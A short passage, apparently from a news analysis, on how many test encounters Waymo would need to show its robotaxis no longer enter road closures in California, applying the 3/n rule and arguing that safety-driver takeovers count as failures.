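California will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work, but the state's announcement does not include the number of tests required. By the 3/n rule, about 150 encounters with closures without an entry would support a limit of one entry in 50 closures, and about 3,000 would support a limit of one in 1,000. Those encounters should include closed ramps, rows of cones and moving police vehicles, and use the software Waymo intends to release. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can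 take over before a car reaches the workers. Each takeover to keep a car out of a closed lane should count as a failure.
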